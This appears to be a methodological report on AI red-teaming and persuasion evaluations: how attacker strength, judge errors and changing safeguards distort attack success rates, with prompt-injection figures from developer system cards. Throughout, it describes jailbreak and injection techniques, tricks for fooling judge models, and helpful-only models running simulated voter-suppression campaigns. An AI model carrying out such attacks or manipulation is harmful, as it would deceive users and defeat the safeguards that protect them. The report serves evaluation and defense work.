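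Because social-science scores are linked to attack success, Panfilov and colleagues suggest that developers measure how persuasive their models are. These results complicate that suggestion. General ability had a rank correlation of 0.90 with success at changing a listener's opinion, 0.58 with MakeMeSay, −0.04 with MakeMePay and −0.57 with False Claim. A single persuasion score therefore wouldn't identify the best attackers unless the task resembled the attack and the models didn't refuse it.

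### Measuring willingness separately

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures only whether a model tries to persuade a user. The test assigns the model a statement to argue for or against in a conversation with the user. A judge model then records whether each of the model's messages makes any attempt to persuade the user of the assigned position. The user's opinion doesn't have to change, so the result depends much less on how gullible the user is. It can still depend on the user somewhat, because the user's replies influence what the model writes next.

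Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test on models from late 2025, using topics that almost everyone would consider harmful, such as radicalization. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, although its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had done so only 35% of the time. Upgrading the persuader in a firmness test to a newer model from the same company can evidently make it much more willing to try.

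A low attempt rate describes how a model responds to a plain request. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a summary of the 2025 study, reports that jailbreaking easily overcomes the models' reluctance, and argues for measuring attempts as well as success. A model that rarely tries to persuade may still be very persuasive once someone has jailbroken it.

### Influence campaigns run by helpful-only models

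Developers can avoid a model's reluctance by testing a helpful-only version of it. Anthropic does this in a test where the model runs a simulated social media campaign. In one scenario the campaign aims to depress turnout for a candidate, and in the other it aims to inflame divisions within a country. The fully trained models refused both tasks, so their results would not have measured their ability.

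In the May 2026 version of the test, the helpful-only Claude Opus 4.8 met 73.3% of the criteria in the voter suppression scenario, compared with 57.1% for Opus 4.7. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.8's gains came mainly from recovering after obstacles such as account suspensions, and that its content was about as good as Opus 4.7's. The score therefore measures the ability to run an operation more than the ability to persuade readers.

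Anthropic rebuilt the test in July with stronger simulated defenses and a new scale, so the May percentages aren't comparable with later scores. The table combines results from the July and September system cards. Each score is out of 32 points and is the median of eight runs at the highest difficulty.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
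| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. A model at that level could run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It could also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without them noticing.

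Anthropic nevertheless classified the result as inconclusive, because the score was too close to the maximum for the test to separate ability levels near the threshold, and because Claude simulated the users in the audience. Only the simulated audience is a reason to think that the score overstates the danger. When a score is near the maximum, the model's real ability might be well above what the test can measure. The test remains in use, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on influence campaigns in the November system card.

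### How firm is the listener?

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), from which Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted False Claim, defines a listener's resistance as

resistance = 1 − persuader's success rate.

By this definition, a model has a separate level of resistance for each persuader. The False Claim results show how much these levels can differ, because every persuader was tested against the same model, GPT-4.1-mini.

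| Paragraphs used | Success rate | GPT-4.1-mini's apparent resistance |
|---|---|---|
| All of GPT-5.6 Sol's | about 33% | about 67% |
| The median model's, when it supported the claim | 63% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's, when it supported the claim | 91% | 9% |

The 33% figure holds only if paragraphs correcting the claim never misled the listener. The 91% figure may be somewhat too high, since GPT-5.6 Sol could have been more willing to argue for falsehoods that sounded plausible. Even so, a developer who used this persuader without reading its messages would probably conclude that GPT-4.1-mini resists most false claims, when it had often received no argument for them.

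*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) paired models as persuader and listener in moral dilemmas. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their original decisions in almost half of the ambiguous scenarios, while other models changed theirs less often. Models differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others, which suggests that the persuader matters less than the listener. However, even a weak persuader can find plenty of arguments when a dilemma has no clear answer. Getting a listener to accept a plain falsehood probably takes more skill and a greater willingness to deceive.

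*Persuade Me If You Can* (2025), by Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, is a framework for testing both roles. In the version that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, persuader and listener exchange seven messages, and the listener rates its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 before and after. Listeners start from different opinions, so the score divides the change by the largest change possible in that direction:

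score = change in rating / largest possible change.

The score is the distance a listener moves toward agreement divided by the distance it could have moved. On a scale that ends at 5, a move from 2 to 4 scores 2/3, and a move from 4 to 5 scores 1. Without the division, a model that already agreed with most claims would seem hard to persuade only because it had little room to move. But the division also means that a one-point move can count as complete success.

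### More turns give more chances to slip

Anthropic's tests of harmful conversations resemble firmness tests. Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user who gradually steers the model under test toward something it shouldn't do. On single harmful requests about elections, Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response 99.67% of the time, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 90% of the longer conversations. For child safety, the figures were 99.90% and 84%.

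These differences could arise even if persistence doesn't make the model more likely to respond badly, because the longer tests use other scenarios and count a whole conversation as a failure after one bad response. With a constant 1% chance of a bad response to each message, about 10% of ten-message conversations would fail.

Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which is better evidence of persuasion. A tester could measure the effect of the persuader's arguments by adding a control in which the user repeats the request the same number of times without giving a new reason. If the model gives in just as often, the arguments contributed nothing.

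### Prompting and training the persuader

Experiments on people show that a persuader's training and instructions matter a lot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade increased its effect on people's opinions by as much as 51%, and changing its prompt increased the effect by as much as 27%. Both made more difference than tailoring the arguments to the individual.

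These increases are relative, so if a model moved people's opinions by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 27% increase would bring that to about 10 points and a 51% increase to about 12. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model with different prompts and get results that differ by about a quarter. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so testers who look for the strongest persuader may choose one that misleads people more.

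The persuader's size seems to matter less. In another large experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested single political messages, larger models' advantage mostly disappeared after adjustment for basics such as staying on topic. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), which draws on data from social media, found that larger models were generally more persuasive but that targeted training greatly improved smaller ones. A firmness test whose persuader is an ordinary chatbot with a one-line instruction is therefore likely to underestimate what a determined adversary could do with the same model.

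### Can a model stand in for a person?

The choice of simulated listener can matter as much as the choice of persuader, but it doesn't always. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the listener, and the new rankings correlated with the originals at 0.77 and 0.83. Rerunning the tests with the original listener gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.72, so changing the listener altered the order of the models about as much as chance did.

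The listener's instructions had a larger effect. In one test, the persuader tries to get the listener to agree to a harmless request, and GPT-4.1-mini accepted almost every request unless its prompt told it to resist. In another, the persuader encourages the listener to eat less meat. The rankings of the fifteen models with an easily persuaded persona and with a resistant one were somewhat opposite (correlation −0.30). The best persuader for a sympathetic listener may therefore do badly with a stubborn one, and averaging the two results hides this.

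Models can persuade real people, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that they can do it better than experts. It is uncertain whether a model's score against a simulated person predicts its effect on a real one. According to a review that Dementaviciute and colleagues cite, automated tests agree well with human judgments when they score the quality of an argument, but the agreement is mixed when they measure changes in belief or behavior. Those changes are what a developer worried about manipulation most needs to predict.

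A simulated person has no savings to lose and no friends to consult the next day. The simulated mark in MakeMePay may hand over $50 because its instructions allow it and a generous reply fits the story. TakeOverBench calls for regular, controlled tests on people. Testers can't ethically try to stop real people from voting, but they could test the same persuaders on harmless topics with both real and simulated people. If the simulated results rank the persuaders differently from the results with real people, even on a topic like eating meat, testers shouldn't rely on simulated results for election campaigns.

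### When changing one's mind is right

Giving in is by definition a failure in a jailbreak test, but not in a persuasion test, where the listener may have been wrong to begin with and a good argument for a true claim ought to succeed. A model that never changed its mind would have perfect resistance but would be useless in a discussion.

Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly at first. A persuader then argues against every answer, using good arguments when the answer is wrong. Model X abandons 5% of its right answers and corrects 10% of its wrong ones, while Model Y abandons 10% and corrects 80%. X would appear firmer in a test that used only false claims, but after these conversations X is right on 69.5% of questions and Y on 87%.

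Testers can avoid some of the ambiguity by choosing cases where giving in is clearly wrong. Anthropic measures how often a model agrees with a user about something the model knows is incorrect. Opus 5 did this more often than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview but less often than other recent Claude models. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* found that persuasion was largely ineffective when one choice was clearly better. That result is more informative than the high rates of changed answers on ambiguous dilemmas, where a reasonable listener might well reconsider.

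*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which considers models as aids to legal decisions, describes earlier work on helping models tell good arguments from misleading ones. It also notes that most studies have one persuader and one listener, while a court hears two sides. With two persuaders, a tester can swap their sides to see whether the decision depends on the merits of the case or the skill of the advocate.

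A test of discernment that uses a single persuader works only if the persuader argues about equally well for true and false claims. A safety-trained persuader may not do this. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected most of the false claims it was supposed to defend, and it would presumably have defended true ones. A listener that believed whatever it read would then accept the true claims and reject most of the false ones, so it would appear very discerning.

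## Can an attacker be too strong, or of the wrong kind?

A weak attacker makes a target look safer than it is, but tests can also make a target look too vulnerable. An attacker will succeed more often than real adversaries would if it can read the target's internals, fail thousands of times without losing its account, or edit text that no outsider could reach. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

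### The worst case and the likely case

Nasr and colleagues want tests of defenses for language models to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. Designers of ciphers make the same assumption about their enemies, a rule that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Nasr and colleagues also put no artificial limit on the attacker's computation, because they are asking whether a defense works at all. A defense may still rely on attackers running out of computation, as ciphers do, but breaking it must then take more computation than current technology can supply, which rules out a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours.

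Ehghaghi and colleagues also start from Kerckhoffs' rule, but they think security depends on how much effort an adversary must spend to break a system. They borrow the idea of a "work factor" to describe this effort. Suppose a tester asks two models for a defamatory article, and one complies at once while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. ASR@10 is 100% for both, although the second took ten times the effort. Real attackers have limited money and prefer attacks that are profitable, so a defender can deter them by making attacks expensive.

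A simple formula shows the reasoning:

attacker's expected profit per victim = p × V − c,

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success is worth and c is the cost of the attempt. If p is 10% and V is $2,000, an attack that costs $50 earns $150 on average. If a defense raises the cost to $500, the same attack loses $300, although its success rate hasn't changed.

However, c can fall quickly. An attack that cost $10,000 to develop costs $10 per victim if it works on a thousand victims. The argument from cost is therefore strongest when the attacker has to tailor each attack, and weakest for a universal jailbreak that one person finds and others copy.

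MELON, the defense that runs an agent twice, shows how the two views differ. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without MELON and 71% with it, so the defense barely helped in the worst case. But among scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success nearly doubled, from 58 to 110. The extra 52 queries would hardly hinder a criminal unless the service limited queries.

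Under both views, the goal is to find the highest success rate that any permitted attacker can reach, but they differ on which attackers to permit. The worst case is the right standard for decisions that are hard to reverse or where one failure would be disastrous, such as releasing an open model or letting an agent move money without approval. It is also the right standard for a paper's claim that a defense is robust. It is much less useful for deciding which of two weaknesses to fix first or how strict to make account limits, because nearly every current target fails in the worst case.

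*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes two good reasons to study attacks, finding real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding, and asks researchers to state which one they have in mind. For scientific understanding, an artificial problem with exact rules may be best, even if no real attacker would ever face it.

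### Advantages that real adversaries lack

The largest advantage an attacker can have is access to the target model. GCG, which searches for strings of tokens that make a model comply, needs the target's internals, so outsiders can't run it on a closed model. They have to optimize the strings on an open model and hope they also work on the closed one. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' test, such strings worked on only about 15% of requests. Rando and colleagues point out that some researchers even let the attacker retrain the target. That is a fair test of a model anyone can download, but not of a chatbot that people can reach only through a website. Seeing the probabilities the target assigns to its words, or a filter's confidence score, is a smaller advantage of the same kind.

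Unlimited queries are another advantage. Schwinn and colleagues (2026) left closed models out of *A Coin Flip for Safety* partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended. A determined adversary can open new accounts, so suspensions hinder an attack more than they prevent it. How much they help also depends on how many queries it takes to break the target. Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of 13 queries against an undefended agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and few services could suspend an account that quickly without also suspending many innocent customers.

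A tester who finds a successful attack can remove these advantages one at a time to see which it needed. If the attack still works without the probabilities and with only ten queries, it didn't need the generous conditions. A failed attack is more informative under generous conditions than under strict ones. If a skilled attacker with the weights, the defense's source code and a week of computation can't break a target, an equally skilled criminal without those advantages probably can't either.

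OpenAI's rules for GPT-Red combine realistic limits with some generous conditions.

| | What OpenAI allowed | Compared with a real outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Text the attacker could change | One tool response or a few unprivileged files | Realistic |
| Form of the attack | Sometimes had to match the tool's normal format or stay within a set length | Realistic |
| Knowledge of the task | Usually the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack | Generous, since an outsider often has to guess these |
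| Feedback | Sometimes the target's full run and the probabilities of its tokens | Generous |
| Queries | A limited number, with no penalty for failure | Generous |
| Safeguards around the model | Absent from the test on contest scenarios | Generous |

The first row excludes, for example, the file that holds a user's standing instructions to a coding agent. An attacker who can edit that file already controls much of what the agent does and hardly needs an injection. An attacker that replaced an image in a search result also had to keep the facts the user needed, because a page that no longer answered the user's question would be an implausible attack.

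Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the safeguards "inflates the attack success rates", but they don't estimate by how much. Readers can't calculate this from the share of ordinary attacks that filters stop. If filters stop 90% of them, GPT-Red's 4% success rate wouldn't necessarily fall to 0.4%, because an attacker that can query the whole system will look for attacks that also pass the filters.

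Giving the attacker generous access makes more sense in training than in a test of real-world risk. An attacker that sees probabilities may find weaknesses sooner, and the developer can fix them whether or not a criminal would have found them.

### Successes that should not count

Some successful attacks would be useless to any adversary. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a model to repeat a harmful text, which the attacker must already have. OpenAI's checks rejected such requests, along with jailbreaks that didn't resemble a plausible conversation. The request for a reply in Chinese is similar. It broke a badly worded rule against symbols, but the target did nothing its developer would mind.

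An attacker that learns from a score may also raise it without getting closer to its goal. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, on a defense called StruQ, the attacker could choose both its message and the phrase the target had to produce. It learned to repeat a string many times. This raised the score because language models tend to continue a repetition, but it showed nothing about the defense.

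Models that act as judges can be easy to mislead. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an evaluation of 15 ways to attack them. Changing only the judge's prompt template altered its robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Ordinary attacks failed against a commercial judging service from Alibaba, but when researchers combined optimized text with a long irrelevant ending, the average scores rose from about 1.5 to over 6. These attacks targeted the judge on purpose, but a jailbreak attacker that keeps whatever scores well could find the same tricks by accident.

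A judge's mistakes can also make a defense look better than it is. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the defense blocks every response that the judge would label harmful. The measured attack success rate is then always zero, even if the judge misses half of the harmful responses.

Schwinn and colleagues compared four judge models with more than 6,600 human labels, the largest such check described here. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. For Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests, HarmBench's own judge was 45% accurate.

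Moving the threshold for calling a response harmful didn't help. Schwinn and colleagues calculated the chance that one of the judges, JailJudge, would score a random harmful response above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.50, and on Llama's responses the result was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

People labeled only responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that judges rarely get wrong. The coin-flip result therefore applies only to doubtful responses. Those responses still matter a great deal when the target is robust, because almost every attempt fails and the measured success rate depends on a few flagged cases.

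The judge's errors also changed which attack looked best. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which shuffles letters and tries again, had the highest measured success rate. It had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also found harmful. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and each one is another chance for the judge to wrongly flag a harmless response.

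When an attack stops at the first flagged response, the tester can fairly correct its success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. If the judge flags a response on 90% of requests and its precision is 40%, the corrected rate is 36%. If the tester instead collects five flagged responses per request and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is really harmful is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and the corrected rate is 83%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses before counting a success. The errors probably cluster on particular requests rather than being independent, so someone should still read the responses.

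Adding judges is a limited remedy because they can make the same mistakes. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Franco's panel of five models should have removed many isolated mistakes, but it may have kept shared ones.

### When are two success rates comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must measure its quantity validly. Published comparisons often fail the first condition. In one study, an attack that varies the target's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%, but the first attack had 392 responses per request to choose from, while GCG had one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

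They also measured how often repetition alone succeeds. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with more randomness in its responses. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, the best reached 88% and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap means little, but a new jailbreak clearly should outperform repetition before it is called effective.

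The requests themselves can make a comparison invalid. Some of those 160 were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the political activities category against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards, but answering a harmless request isn't a failure.

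In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran for human red-teamers, people attacked the same task with and without each defense. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the share of submissions that succeeded was higher with the PromptGuard filter (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), and higher with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). A filter that only blocks suspicious text can hardly make an agent more vulnerable. More likely, different people attacked the two versions, or successful contestants kept resubmitting shorter versions of attacks that already worked. The share of successful submissions depends partly on who took part and how they spent their time.

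Results may not be comparable even when researchers repeat the same test. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update closed models without announcing it, so two researchers who name the same model may have tested different versions. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack, because a single average can hide errors that favor one target or attack.

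### Strong attackers with the wrong skills

An attacker that is very strong in one setting can be weak in the setting that matters. The search for jailbreaks in classical Chinese succeeded almost every time, but an attacker that writes only modern English would never have found them. Bullwinkel and colleagues' untrained 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded more than twice as often in conversations as with single messages, so a test with single messages doesn't show how vulnerable a product is if it allows long conversations.

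An attacker can also be the wrong kind for a test because of the medium it works in. An agent that works from screenshots may be vulnerable to instructions in a picture, which an attacker that writes only text can't produce. OpenAI gave GPT-Red an image generator for this purpose, and one of GPT-Red's attacks was a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a web address for stealing data printed on it.

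Giving the attacker more computation can also reverse a ranking of models. Ehghaghi and colleagues used PAIR to attack Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training. The ordinary model resisted better when the attacker used little computation, but the safety-trained model resisted better when it used more. When the attack used fixed disguises instead, the safety training made harassment and bullying harder to elicit, but it gave attackers more success on cybercrime for the same computation.

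The attacker's expertise is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer worries that a novice could use a chatbot to carry out a dangerous procedure. An expert red-teamer's success may overstate what a novice could do, because the expert knows which step is difficult, asks about it in the right terms and notices when the response is wrong. Schwinn and colleagues' labelers counted a response as harmful if the model complied, even if the instructions would not have worked. That is reasonable for measuring refusals, but a novice who follows faulty instructions will probably fail.

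Using a novice attacker to test for an expert threat is the more dangerous mistake. An expert who already knows nine of ten steps needs only the tenth, and might get it from a response that a judge marks as incomplete. A question about that one step may also look harmless. An attacker model that asks for the whole procedure at once will get a refusal and miss this weakness.

### One assistant and three adversaries

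Other areas of security already match protection to the adversary. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024), a study of the theft of AI models, ranks adversaries from opportunistic criminals to states with enormous resources. The top level is roughly a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses five such levels to assess what it would take to protect a given research secret from a given adversary. Preparing for too strong an adversary can burden researchers, because the highest levels of protection may restrict their travel and communication.

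The same approach works for attack tests. This table gives invented figures for a hypothetical law firm whose AI assistant chats with clients, reads incoming email and files documents.

| | Casual user | Skilled criminal | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | See the assistant's hidden instructions | Change the bank details on an invoice | Copy one client's files without anyone noticing |
| Access | The chat window | Email to the firm, and a subscription to the same assistant for practice | Full details of the defense and a stolen copy of the model |
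| Practice | None | 1,000 queries, $5,000, two weeks | Unlimited queries, $5 million, a year |
| Attempts on the firm | 20 messages | 10 emails | 1 email |
| Attacker in the test | Public jailbreaks and an ordinary chatbot that rewords them | A strong open model without refusals, which revises its attacks | The best trained attacker available, working with human experts |
| What counts as success | The instructions appear in a response | The account number in the stored invoice changes | The files reach an outside server and no alarm goes off |
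| Share of test cases in which the attack succeeds | 1% | 20% | 70% |

The firm's safeguards stay on in all three tests. Practice and live attempts need separate limits, because a criminal can fail a thousand times on his own subscription before he sends the firm anything. Stopping the test after ten queries would understate his strength, and allowing a thousand emails to the firm would overstate it, because someone there might notice.

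The firm can probably ignore the 1% result, as long as its hidden instructions contain no secrets. It should still repeat the test as chatbots improve, because casual users can ask them for help. The 20% result is serious, and the firm could require a person to phone the client before any bank details change, then run the test again. More safety training probably won't lower the 70% enough, so the firm should keep that client's files away from the assistant.

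Even the 70% is not a state's overall chance of obtaining the files, because a state could also bribe an employee or steal a laptop. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human and organizational weaknesses as highly feasible routes for adversaries at every level. If the assistant resisted every attack in the test, the state would probably try one of these routes instead.

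## Which attackers do AI companies use, and can their results be compared?

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for its own models in the system cards that accompany its major releases, but these rates can't always be compared from one model to the next. The rate for coding agents rose from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 7% for Opus 4.8, but the two figures come from different attackers, so the rise doesn't show that the agents became easier to hijack. The tests of browser agents used different safeguards, so the drop from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 0% for Opus 5 doesn't show that those agents became immune.

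### The attackers in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic uses Shade, the adaptive attacker from Gray Swan, to test coding agents and agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against older Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the new ones, with 200 attempts per scenario.

Browser agents have faced different attackers. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it used an in-house "best-of-N" attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work. This attacker had 100 attempts per environment. Professional red-teamers later wrote harder attacks.

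| System card | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Contests and fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Shade | Shade | Automated attacker | ART benchmark |
| Opus 4.8, May | Retrained Shade | Shade, as for Opus 4.7 | Attacks by professional red-teamers | ART and a one-week bug bounty |
| Opus 5, July | Same as May | Same as May | Same as May | IPI benchmark, 1,130 attacks |
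| Fable 5.1, September | Same as May, plus a stronger Shade | Same as May | Attacks from the same source, fewer environments | IPI benchmark, 1,804 attacks |

Most of these tests run with and without probes, which are small detectors that flag text in tool results that looks like a planted instruction. Some products also offer "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

Results can differ widely even within one system card. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in the coding test failed in all 200 attempts. In the computer-use test, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

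In the May bug bounty, human red-teamers attacked the new model directly. They competed for a week on 12 scenarios without knowing which model they faced. Each could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so variations on one trick couldn't inflate the count. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7 but more robust than Sonnet 4.6. The bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when its card came out, and the prompt-injection tests in the Fable 5.1 card don't include one.

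In the later card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. Mowshowitz lists a section on prompt injection in another later card, the November one for Fable 5.2.

### Coding agents: from 0% to 7%

By May, the existing version of Shade could no longer find successful attacks against Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger one against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Anthropic warned readers not to compare the results with those in earlier cards, and it retested some older models with the new attacker. It did not retest Opus 4.6, so readers can't tell from the card whether Opus 4.8 is more or less robust than Opus 4.6.

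The tests in the July card used the same attacker as those in the May card, so the results from both cards can go in one table. All the models were tested with extended thinking on and without probes.

| Target | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2.34% | 24 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
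| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 |

These comparisons are much better than the one between 0% and 7%. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded three times as often as attacks on Opus 4.7, but in about the same number of scenarios. Opus 4.8 was therefore worse than Opus 4.7 against attackers who get one try, but about as good against those who can keep trying.

(The May card labels the 7.03% as the result of "1 attempt". With one attempt in each of 40 scenarios, the result would have to be a multiple of 2.5%, so this must be the average over all the attempts, as Anthropic describes it in July. If Shade improves as it goes along, its first attempts succeed less often than that.)

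The table is still biased because Shade was trained against Sonnet 4.6 but not against Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Sonnet 4.6 might have looked better against an attacker trained on other models, and Opus 5 would probably look worse against one trained on Opus 5. Some of the apparent progress may come from the newer targets being less like the models Shade was trained against.

### Two versions of Shade on the same scenarios

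For the September card, Gray Swan trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic published results for both versions on the same 40 scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, again with thinking on.

| Target | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
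| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 is the same model in every column. If Anthropic had just switched attackers, readers would have seen a rate of 0.56% in July and 90.93% in September, and some would have concluded that Anthropic had made the model much worse.

The ranking of the models also changes. Opus 5 has the second-lowest attack success rate against the earlier Shade and the highest against the stronger one. With probes, Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate. The probes stop four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed against Opus 5, but only about a fifth of those against Sonnet 5. They also don't stop a persistent attacker. Even with probes, the stronger Shade broke Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

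Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test, because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it is later tested on and real attackers don't know their target that well. That is a good reason not to read 90.93% as the risk to a customer. The earlier Shade also trained on the test scenarios, so its low rates aren't estimates of that risk either.

### When the target changes as well

Opus 5 had a rate of 0.56% in the July card and 2.68% in the September card, although the attacker was apparently the same. The increase was larger between Mythos 5 (0.45% in July) and Fable 5 (9.70% in September), which are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

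These increases come mostly from a safeguard. When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, it can pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers instead. The September tests were the first to include this fallback. According to Anthropic, in the test with the earlier Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5, 95% for Fable 5.1, 57% for Opus 5 and none for Sonnet 5. Ranking the models by how rarely Opus 4.8 answered for them gives the same order as the "Earlier Shade" column.

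A rough check supports this explanation for Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests and attacks on it succeeded 7.03% of the time, it alone would account for a success rate of 4.0%, more than the overall 2.68%. A safeguard meant to prevent the models from helping hackers had made these products easier to hijack.

The attacker also affects how often the fallback happens. With the stronger Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, compared with 95% before. All the successful attacks were on responses from Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. But the classifier chose which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and those it passed to Opus 4.8 may have included the attacks most likely to work. If so, it is unknown how Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

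The same figures suggest that little of July's progress may remain against a stronger attacker. The earlier Shade succeeded about twelve times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5, so the improvement against that attacker was real. But if 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8 and all the successes came from those, the stronger Shade hijacked Opus 4.8 about 89% of the time (56.87% divided by 64%). Its success rate against Opus 5 was 90.93%, including an unknown share of requests that Opus 4.8 answered.

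Gray Swan also found that runs labeled "without thinking" in the earlier tests had mistakenly allowed the Claude 5 models to think. In the computer-use test, Opus 5's rate without thinking was 0.39% in the July card and 3.57% in September, after the correction. Part of that increase could come from the fallback, although it was much rarer in this test, affecting 10% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1.

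### Browser agents: from 31.5% to 0%

The attack success rate on Anthropic's automated browser test fell close to zero with Opus 4.8, so the test could no longer show differences between strong models. Professional red-teamers then developed new attacks against Opus 4.7 in more complex web environments. Anthropic also used these attacks on other models, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments.

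The results in the July card can be properly compared. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| | No safeguards | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The drop from 31.5% to 0% in this table reflects changes to both the model and the safeguards. The better model cut the rate to between an eighth and a ninth of its earlier level. Auto mode cut it far more, and with it customers of the older model would have faced only one successful attack in 1,290 attempts.

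The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the zero as a result for browser agents running Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. That is accurate, since auto mode is part of that software, but the headline credits the model with a result that the safeguards had nearly achieved without it.

The zero also comes from fixed attacks, which people wrote for Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't describe anyone revising them to get past Opus 5 or auto mode. In May, Anthropic had cautioned that attacks found this way may miss weaknesses specific to newer models. Even if the environments are independent, zero successes in 129 of them is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% for the same kind of attack.

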